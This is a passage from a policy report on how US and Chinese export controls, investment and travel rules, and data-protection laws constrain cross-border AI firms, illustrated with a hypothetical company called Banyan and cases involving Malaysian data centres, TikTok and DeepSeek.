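| Banyan's Singapore office, 1,000 H100s for its own engineers | 15.8 million | Not on the rule's wording, as Banyan is not Chinese under this test |

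The third row shows a weak point. A developer could rent clusters from two operators that don't know about each other and connect the clusters itself, and each operator would see a customer below the threshold. Slow connections between sites make it harder to train one large model this way, but the developer could easily use one site for training and the other for experiments.

Under the rule, Banyan's Singapore office can rent as much computing as it likes for its own engineers. But the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and Banyan's subsidiary in Beijing is headquartered there. If the Singapore office signed the contract and the Beijing engineers did the training, BIS could argue that the computing was for the subsidiary. An operator would have to ask who would use the computing as well as who would pay for it.

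The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, so a Chinese shopping app could keep renting chips abroad to decide which products to show its users. Because the same chips can train a language model, limiting the exemption to recommendation systems depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is running.

### Existing data centres and new shipments

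Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese firms have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Washington can enforce this by refusing the operator's next chip order, without seizing chips in Johor or sending anyone there. The threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs for the next few years.

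Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS now treats their old contracts as violations.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. According to Stan, the rule describes these countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep bringing chips into Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with only Malaysian customers must apply for one. The exemption does not appear to cover the separate worldwide duty on computing for Chinese firms.

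American lawmakers want to add several further controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

### Early effects

The rule is only a few weeks old, and most of the evidence of its effects on Chinese developers comes from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters planned for that month. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

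Neither report shows that the rule has delayed a model. Z.ai was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot estimated the effect of losing all access to overseas chips, but the rule allows smaller rentals, and BIS could license larger ones. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, Moonshot currently has no equally good replacement for those chips.

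Another Business Times headline from the same week reported that Asian data centre operators were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but it may have other causes, and almost three weeks of that period came before the rule took effect.

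Lenders had also become nervous before the rule appeared. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to banking executives. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". Some operators had signed large electricity contracts and reserved half of the capacity for Chinese clients. Others are less exposed because they also host ordinary cloud services for social media and e-commerce.

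### Malaysia's response

The Malaysian government has largely co-operated. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story. He also wanted Washington to explain how the rule would treat services to third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips, and "cannot simply accuse" them.

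After the Entity List announcement, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every operator in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven listed companies. The advice is broader than the American restriction, which concerns the supply of controlled American items. But an operator that ignored the advice would not necessarily be breaking Malaysian law.

Malaysia has reasons to help. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Washington has also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion.

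Malaysian officials can inspect data centres, which is the important fact for a safety regulator. They have visited those that Speedmatrix occupied, and the ministry describes these visits as routine monitoring. Officials could in principle ask for records of who trained which model there, although checking where chips are takes far less expertise than reviewing a model's safety tests.

### Buying access to a model

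A Chinese company that cannot rent enough chips to train its own model may still be able to use an American model. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a *Financial Times* investigation. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the United States accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the listing did not make the sales illegal.

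BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners abroad use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer who sends a question to GPT or Gemini receives an answer but not the model's weights. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position considerably without overturning it.

BIS's November rule covered third-country access to chips but did not require a similar licence for access to models. It also removed a control on model weights that BIS had never enforced. The sales that OpenAI and Google confirmed in July would therefore probably still be lawful. Sales to a very large customer might be an exception. If a data centre in Malaysia needed more than 760 H100s to answer one Chinese company's questions, BIS might say that the data centre was providing significant computing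 power "for" that company, even though the company never controlled the chips.

Companies can be stricter than the law. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, including China. A wholly owned Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore could not become a customer. Banyan would pass this ownership test, because only 20% of its shares belong to a Chinese company and its founders hold theirs as individuals.

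Anthropic could introduce its ban without waiting for Congress or a licensing office, and it can close an account as soon as it finds a prohibited owner. It also sees how customers use its models, which BIS ordinarily does not. But the ban binds only Anthropic's customers. A Chinese company that Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI or Google, so it may be little affected, while Anthropic loses the revenue. Anthropic can also change its terms at any time, and a customer who lies about its owners risks losing its account but does not risk the export penalties that BIS can impose.

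A public rule would cover every American seller and let officials investigate false statements. It would also give customers a published standard and a way to apply for exceptions. But it would be hard to decide what to count. For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security can add up total processing performance. For models, it would have to choose whether to limit the number of questions, the model's abilities or the customer's use. Billing records may not distinguish a clerk at Tencent's Singapore office who translates invoices from an engineer who uses the same model to design an AI system.

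Company measures can still have an effect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation reportedly slowed Z.ai, and they were already causing delays before the chip rule took effect. The safeguards protect the companies' commercial interests as well as American security, so the companies have a reason to enforce them even without government oversight.

### Do any chip licences require safety?

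In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on licences to sell some chips, including the H200, to China. It previously presumed that it would refuse these licences, but now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders. It may ship to China at most half as much of the product, measured by computing power, as American customers have received. It must also describe how the recipient will check its customers, and list any remote users who are in China or whose ultimate parent company is Chinese.

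An independent American laboratory must test the speed and memory of a sample of chips from each shipment, but nobody has to test the models that the chips will train. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. That condition concerns the customer's purpose, so a developer that wanted only to sell an office assistant could comply and still release a model that helped someone else make a biological weapon.

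One licence condition might affect safety by accident. If a cloud provider rents out licensed chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on model weights trained on those chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model without permission. BIS was probably thinking about the Chinese military, and the condition applies whether or not the model is dangerous.

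Under the same policy, BIS will consider a licence for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but it still presumes it will refuse one for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A Chinese developer might therefore find it easier to get the chips at home, where foreign inspectors are least able to see how it uses them.

The Biden administration came closer to linking chips with safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the unenforced rule of January 2025, was meant to give advanced chips and models to countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* put it. The related scheme for pre-approved data centres shows that officials mostly had security in mind. *Export License Exception Expanded*, a bulletin on that scheme's introduction in 2024,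 mentions high standards for physical security and cybersecurity. Such standards make a model harder to steal, but they do not make it safer to use.

### Using chips to bargain for safety tests

BIS could attach a safety condition to a licence under the November rule. Suppose Moonshot wanted to rent 2,000 H100s in Johor. BIS could license the shipment on condition that the data centre operator kept the trained weights on site until an approved laboratory had tested whether the model helped with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The operator would put the same condition in its contract with Moonshot. The January policy already has a similar requirement: exporters must get promises from the recipient about what the recipient's customers will do.

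The operator could partly enforce the condition, because the weights would be on its machines. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so an operator that watched outgoing traffic might notice someone copying it. After the test, however, Moonshot could take the weights to China and train the model further, and the laboratory would not know how the released version behaved.

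The main objection is that conditions on American chips give Chinese developers another reason to buy Chinese ones. Once a developer has moved to Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, American officials can no longer withhold the chips it uses, and Malaysian officials can no longer inspect the data centre. Chinese developers may also reasonably worry that American officials will use a safety condition as a pretext to refuse any competitive model. And the Chinese government might forbid its companies to hand their best models to an American laboratory.

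This objection is strong against refusing access altogether but weaker against requiring a modest test. Moonshot expects to lose six months or more per release without overseas chips. If a test took three weeks, Moonshot would still be much better off accepting it than giving up the chips. Refusing access would push the company towards Chinese suppliers at least as hard as a test would, without producing any test results. Washington's bargaining position weakens as Chinese chips improve, so it would have to offer access in exchange for testing while American chips are still enough of an advantage for companies to accept.

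Much would depend on who ran the tests. The laboratories that check H200s must have American headquarters, which makes sense for chips that are about to leave the United States. A Chinese developer might more readily accept a Singaporean or Malaysian laboratory, and the host government could give it a legal right to enter the data centre, but BIS would then have to trust the results of a test it did not control.

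## Can a state control the people and know-how inside a firm?

An engineer who has trained a large model can use much of what they learned at another employer. Some of this knowledge is never written down, such as which data mixtures failed or why a training run broke down. Suppose a laboratory tries twenty training methods at $2 million each and only one works. An engineer who remembers which one could save a rival up to $38 million without copying a file. The United States tries to limit such transfers mainly through licences for sharing technology. China relies more on rules about investment, technology exports and travel.

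### Exports inside one office

Under American export rules, a company that lets a foreign person in the United States see controlled technology or source code, or explains the technology to them, has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A company in California can therefore export technology to China without sending anything abroad. American citizens, green card holders and refugees don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, the country is that of their latest citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who has become Canadian counts as Canadian.

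If Banyan, the invented firm from earlier sections, opened an office in San Francisco and kept controlled chip designs there, it might need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa could open the files, though a Chinese colleague with a green card could read them without one. The rule doesn't cover published work or basic research meant for publication, and most of what an AI engineer knows about training language models isn't on the control list.

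Another rule bars US citizens and green card holders, wherever they are, from supporting certain weapons and military-intelligence work without a licence, even if no American product is involved. In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to cover support for making advanced chips at certain factories in China. In a May 2025 policy statement, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, it warned that helping to train AI models for weapons or military-intelligence purposes could also need a licence. An American who joins a Chinese laboratory to improve office-assistant software normally needs no licence.

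### Model weights without a control category

A model's weights hold the results of its developers' work in a form that anyone can copy. In January 2025 BIS created an export category for them, numbered 4E091. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their developers kept the weights private, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Developers would have needed a licence to export these weights or transfer them within a foreign country, as GAO, Congress's audit office, explains. BIS soon told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the category, according to Morrison Foerster.

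An American developer no longer needs an export licence just because its model is large and secret. It could send the weights to its own office in Singapore, and perhaps even to one in Beijing, unless another restriction applied. The Entity List, sanctions and the limits on military and weapons uses still apply. For most other transfers, the main barrier is the developer's wish to keep its model from competitors.

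The deletion also leaves open a route that a cross-border firm could use. Under the 2025 rule, American cloud companies were supposed to be suspicious when they trained a very large model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handed over the weights, since the subsidiary might pass them to its parent. Without the category, a subsidiary could generally send those weights to a parent in Shanghai without a licence, provided no other control applied.

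### China's draft list

China proposed a similar control a month before BIS deleted its own. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

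According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the AI bans would cover techniques for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, models trained on what Chinese law calls core data (the most sensitive class), and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. Technologies for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, designing AI chips and building fast connections between chips in large clusters would be restricted.

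The thresholds for ordinary language models appear in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. A model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

The first threshold nearly matches the one in the American category that BIS deleted a month later. The parameter count covers some models that a computing threshold misses, such as very large ones that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. By 荣's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

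The ranking condition looks hard to apply, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases something, and different rankings disagree. The thresholds for agents raise a similar problem. One covers planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. The result depends heavily on which tasks the developer chooses for the test, and a developer that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to choose hard ones.

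### Why an app is different from a server

China's commerce ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to somewhere abroad, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The weights stay with the developer when a company in Frankfurt uses a model through an API, but if the developer installs the model on the company's servers, the company's engineers may be able to copy, study or further train the weights.

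The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, based on the ministry's answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
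| Customer's servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| New open-weight release | Export with an automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The lightweight version doesn't quite fit the ministry's test, since some weights leave China when a user installs it on a phone. Officials may think a small copy reveals too little of the full model to matter. The ministry's exclusion for APIs also mentions only restricted models, so it's unclear whether foreigners could use a banned model online.

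The exemption for published technology covers models that are already open, such as the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not closed models such as ERNIE 5.0. A developer with a new model could apply for an automatic licence, publish the weights and then share them with anyone. The ministry says it would generally let such exports proceed as soon as the developer reports them. This is a surprisingly easy way around a control meant to keep technology in the country, though publishing the weights doesn't reveal everything the engineers learned while training them.

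Chinese officials had considered going further than the October draft. In July, Reuters reported that they had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Such limits would have directly hurt these companies' foreign sales, most of which the draft does not restrict.

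### Registration before the rules are final

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. But since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first on the Commerce Ministry's website, including for exports already under way.

A company must register before it transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It must also register if the technology's owner, or the person who actually controls it, becomes a foreign party. That would cover a sale like Manus's to Meta if the technology was on the list. On the form, the company states who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it is expected to earn. Companies decide for themselves whether they need to register, and the ministry can add cases by notice.

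玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster, and the article was meant to calm fears that China was blocking AI exports. It doesn't name the models or say how long registration took. The report is still some evidence that registration isn't a hidden ban, but two prominent companies in the first week are a poor guide to how officials would treat a small start-up licensing a closed model to an American buyer.

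None of the listed triggers mentions an employee who moves abroad. Under a broad reading, an engineer who teaches a restricted method to colleagues in Singapore might be licensing it for use there, but the announcement doesn't make this clear.

### Staff, training and passports

Order 837, China's outbound investment regulation, fills part of that gap. Its limits on moving technology also apply to staff transfers, cross-border guidance and training. Banyan could open a sales office in Paris and send a manager to run it, but it might need an export licence to send ten engineers there to rebuild its newest model, even if they carried no files.

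Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics says the regulation is aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors who might move sensitive technology out of Beijing's oversight, according to China Money Network. It may also affect foreign partners, since joint research and technology licensing could need more approvals. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, worries about how much discretion the regulation gives Chinese officials. That discretion probably strengthens the regulation, because a company that can't tell whether a training course in Paris is legal may cancel it.

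Beijing has also put pressure on individuals. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that the travellers would reveal secrets or that American officials would detain them. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel freely abroad. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many researchers the limits affected. They also predate the September 2026 border rules on exit bans.

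### Where the researchers are

American controls on people work best if Chinese developers depend on engineers who work in the United States or hold American citizenship. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. Roughly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

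Most of the first group had not worked in an American laboratory, so American rules on sharing technology could never have applied to them. The study relies on publication records, which can miss an internship or a job at a company that publishes little, so it may understate foreign experience. It also covers only one firm, which is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities. Still, a Chinese developer has built leading models with a mostly home-trained team, which makes it doubtful that Washington could hold China back by controlling the American workforce.

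The United States also depends on researchers from China. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. The sample leaves out students who decided not to come, and people with a house and a green card are less likely to leave than new graduates. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, and about 61% had thought about leaving the country. The two studies cover different people, but together they suggest that many more researchers consider leaving than actually go.

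### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

A company can restrict its staff more tightly than the law does. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and it became one of the most productive in the field. In January 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had barred the laboratory's researchers from work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. Microsoft also refused to hire from or work with universities tied to the Chinese military. Researchers at the laboratory's outpost in Vancouver could use computing power and OpenAI systems that colleagues in Beijing could not.

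A researcher's location therefore determined which tools they could use. A Chinese scientist who moved from Beijing to Vancouver could gain access without changing citizenship or employer. Later in 2024, Microsoft asked several hundred China-based employees in cloud computing and AI to consider transferring to other countries, including the United States and Australia. Transfers were a way for Microsoft to keep these employees while reducing the risk. Order 837 would make such transfers harder for a Chinese company whose engineers knew a restricted technology.

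The laboratory's best-known work also shows how little control a headquarters has over people and know-how. In 2015 four researchers there published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. All four later left, taking the skills that produced it to employers in both countries. Kaiming He went to Facebook and later MIT. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019, and Shaoqing Ren helped found a Chinese self-driving company. Because the paper was public, American export law would not have controlled the design even if all four had stayed.

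### Can controls on people work?

People who think a state can't contain know-how point to careers like these. Engineers change jobs, talk to friends and read each other's papers, and no official can check what someone remembers. DeepSeek's workforce strengthens their case, because a country that trains enough of its own researchers can independently rediscover many methods.

Controls on people have clearly changed behaviour. Within days of the October 2022 rule on chip work, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The machines were mostly outside American control at the time, so the order is fairly good evidence that the rule on people had an effect of its own. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, instead kept his job and moved outside the rule's reach. He had been an American citizen, but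 the company's annual report published in 2025 listed him as Chinese.

The chip example may not carry over well to AI. A chip-printing machine needs regular visits from people who know that model, so its operators notice quickly when the visits stop. An AI engineer can pass on a useful idea in a ten-minute call, so a ban on supporting AI training would be much harder to police. It would also push some engineers to choose a citizenship, as Yin did.

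Controls on people seem able to delay the spread of know-how, and sometimes a delay is enough. If a training method gives its inventor a nine-month lead before others find it, keeping the engineers in the country for a year protects most of the method's value. It does little for an older method, which competitors will probably have found by then. The controls also have a downside for the state that imposes them, since talented people may avoid a job that could lead to the loss of their passport.

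The same rules can hinder safety inspectors. Under China's draft, an American inspector could test Banyan's restricted model through an API without an export licence, but Banyan would need a licence to put the weights on an American server so the inspector could look for hidden behaviour. If the test found that the model could write new malicious code, a detailed report from Beijing on how it did so might contain technology that the draft would ban from export altogether. If the inspector then wanted to question the engineer who trained the model, the engineer could need permission to travel and to answer.

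## What do data laws require of a firm in both countries?

To find out why a chatbot gives Americans bad answers, an engineer in Beijing usually has to read some of their conversations. An American rule now restricts this access, and China has its own rules on sending data abroad. European and South Korean regulators have also used privacy law against TikTok and DeepSeek. Governments therefore have more practice directing the daily work of cross-border AI firms through data law than through any other area of law.

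### The American bulk-data rule

The US Department of Justice's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. It limits commercial deals that give China and five other "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans. The number of people whose data must be involved before the rule applies depends on the kind of data.

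| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genome data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric data | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as an email address with an IP address | 100,000 people |

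If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Companies must add up everything they share with the same counterparty over 12 months (Privacy World, *Countdown to October 6th*, 2025), so health records on 7,000 people in March and another 4,000 in September together exceed the limit. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

An American company may not sell or license such data to a "covered person", or give one access to bulk genome data under any kind of contract. Service contracts, jobs and investments that involve other kinds of data are restricted, meaning they are legal only if the company meets federal security requirements. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) divides these requirements into measures for the organisation and its computer systems, and measures for the data itself.

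Covered persons include companies registered or run in China, foreign companies at least half owned by covered persons, and foreigners who live mainly in China or work for a covered company. Citizenship matters much less than it does under the outbound investment rule. A Chinese citizen in California counts as an American for this purpose, and one who lives in Singapore is not covered unless they work for a covered company.

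Banyan, the invented firm from earlier sections, is not a covered person. Its founders live in Singapore, so their 45% stake doesn't count, and the Chinese investor's 20% is too small on its own. But its Beijing subsidiary is covered because it is registered in China. If the founders were also on the subsidiary's payroll, they would become covered persons themselves. Covered persons would then own 65% of Banyan, so a payroll decision made for tax or visa reasons could cut the whole group off from American data.

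### What the engineers in Beijing can see

Suppose Banyan sets up a Delaware subsidiary to run its chatbot for 400,000 Americans, and 3% of them discuss an illness with it. The subsidiary then has health data on 12,000 people. The rule treats the subsidiary as an American company even though its parent is foreign, so the subsidiary has to comply.

If the Delaware company licensed the conversations to the Beijing laboratory to train the next model, it would break the law. The Justice Department gives an example of a banned deal in which an American self-driving company licenses location data for AI development to its parent in a country of concern. If the Delaware company instead paid the laboratory to find a bug, the contract would probably be a restricted service agreement, and the laboratory's engineers could work on the data under the security requirements. The same engineers might look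 at the same conversations in both cases. A bug fix that feeds into the next training run would be hard to classify.

Routine business within a corporate group, such as payroll and customer support, is exempt. Research and development is not. In another of the department's examples, the exemption does not cover sending financial data to a Chinese subsidiary that is building a software tool. So an engineer in Beijing might be allowed to open a conversation to answer a customer's complaint, but not to improve the model unless the security measures are in place.

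Directly hiring someone in China can still be a restricted transaction. One example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment agreement* is an American financial company that hires a data scientist living in China to build an AI assistant and gives them administrator rights over customers' financial data.

Banyan could move the engineers to San Francisco, where they would count as Americans under the data rule, although those on work visas would still be foreigners under export law. Or it could send the data to Singapore. As long as Banyan isn't a covered person, the Delaware company could license the data to its parent under a contract that bars the parent from selling or licensing it to covered persons. The Delaware company would have to report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. But it knows where most of the group's engineers are, and the arrangement would be an illegal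 evasion if its real purpose was to get the data to Beijing.

The rule can also apply to a finished model. The Justice Department gives the example of an American subsidiary of a Chinese company that trains a chatbot on Americans' health data. The chatbot can repeat some of that data when prompted, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This counts as a banned sale of data if the subsidiary knew or should have known that users could extract the data. Such a firm has a good reason to test its model for memorised personal information before selling access, which is about as close as the rule comes to requiring a safety test.

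However, the main duties fall on American persons and companies, which leaves a large gap. If Banyan's Singapore parent ran the chatbot and collected conversations directly from users in Ohio, no American company would be selling or sharing the data, and the rule as worded would seem not to apply. A Chinese developer with no American subsidiary may therefore face fewer limits than one with an office in the United States.

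### A rule with little enforcement

Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025) reports that officials paused civil enforcement for 90 days, until 8 July 2025, for companies trying in good faith to comply. The remaining duties took effect that October. Law360's *DOJ Poised To Pounce On Data Security Violators* puts the maximum penalties at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and quotes a former prosecutor who expected subpoenas soon.

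Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, writes that the department's data programme has been largely inert since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The section that runs the programme has lost staff, and the administration's 2027 budget request includes no money for it, although the department estimated that it needs only about $15 million a year. Congress authorised ten times as much for the outbound investment programme. Licata helped to build the data programme and wants it funded, so this is not a neutral account, but the budget omission is easy to check. Licata also urges the department to bring its "first civil enforcement actions", which suggests that it had brought none by August 2026.

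Many companies are complying anyway and paying for audits and maps of where their data goes. They may stop if nobody is ever penalised.

### Sending data out of China

China's rules apply to data sent to any country. *Nigel Cory Testimony* (Cory, 2026) describes a system in which companies must classify their data, protect it, store it in China and seek approval to move it abroad, and in which no independent court can review the state's access to that data.

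The main laws are the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set out in March 2024 which transfers need its approval, through what it calls a security assessment. An ordinary company needed one to send abroad:

- any "important data", a class defined by the harm a leak could do to national security, the economy or the public;
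- personal information on more than 1 million people in a year;
- sensitive personal information, such as health or biometric data, on more than 10,000 people in a year.

Operators of critical infrastructure needed an assessment to send any personal information abroad, with some exemptions, such as for travel bookings. Smaller transfers generally needed either a certificate or a standard contract filed with the regulator, but a company sending ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people needed neither. Letting someone abroad read data on a Chinese server counted as sending it.

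These rules had no separate class for AI training data, so the treatment of chatbot conversations depended on their contents. Banyan's Beijing laboratory could send its Singapore office a set of mathematics problems without an assessment, unless the authorities had classed them as important data. It would need an assessment to send the conversations of 2 million Chinese users. Foreign data brought to China for processing and then sent back out was exempt if nobody had added Chinese personal information or important data to it. A firm that trained on American and Chinese conversations together would lose that exemption, so it had a reason to keep them apart.

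How these laws apply to a model trained on the data is less clear. China's draft export controls would ban exports of models trained on core data, the most sensitive class, so the restriction on that data would extend to the model's weights. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) also cites a report that China's commerce ministry may restrict exports of training data itself.

Chinese officials have used data law against a firm with foreign investors before. Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the regulator fined the company and two of its top executives for breaking the data laws. Didi could not sign up new users again until January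 2023. Most of its customers were in China, so a year and a half without new ones may well have hurt it more than the fine. The violations concerned the collection and handling of personal information, but many investors concluded from the timing that Didi was really being punished for the listing.

### Ireland's order against TikTok

The European Union's main privacy law, the GDPR, lets companies send personal data outside the EU only if it stays about as well protected as it would be inside. The European Commission has approved some countries, including the United States and South Korea, as meeting this standard. It hasn't approved China, so a company that sends data there must show that its own contracts and safeguards protect the data well enough.

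TikTok stored Europeans' data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access it remotely. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok's lead data regulator in Europe, treated this access as a transfer to China. In May 2025 it fined the company €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them properly. It also ordered TikTok to make its processing comply with the GDPR within six months or suspend the transfers.

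The commission found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data was safe, as it was required to do. The finding did not depend on proof that a Chinese official had looked at anyone's data. TikTok's own legal assessment had listed ways in which Chinese law, including the laws on counter-espionage and national intelligence, fell short of European standards.

The case also shows how much a regulator depends on what a firm tells it. TikTok said throughout the inquiry that it kept no European data on servers in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had stored some there, and it told the commission in April, shortly before the final decision. TikTok says it has deleted the data.

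TikTok's appeal automatically suspended its duty to pay the fines but not the order on data transfers, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, so TikTok asked the court to suspend the order as well. The Irish High Court's *2025 IEHC 619* (2025) records TikTok's claim that compliance would cost billions of euros, most of which it could never recover even if it won. The regulator replied that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk. The Irish Times' *High Court continues stay on decision TikTok should stop transferring data* (2025) reported that the judge was satisfied that TikTok would suffer significant damage and kept the order on hold. According to RTÉ, the Supreme Court agreed in 2026 to keep it on hold because the wait for a judgment on the appeal would be fairly short.

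At the end of April 2026, almost a year after the decision, TikTok could still let staff in China use the data and did not yet have to pay the fine. The delay is reasonable for a company that may win its appeal, but it would be worrying if the order concerned a model that helped people make weapons. The court allowed the delay partly because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, so a judge might decide differently about a dangerous model.

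### Blocking DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and regulators soon asked what happened to users' conversations. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

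DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads in February at the privacy commission's suggestion. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy, and resumed downloads in late April.

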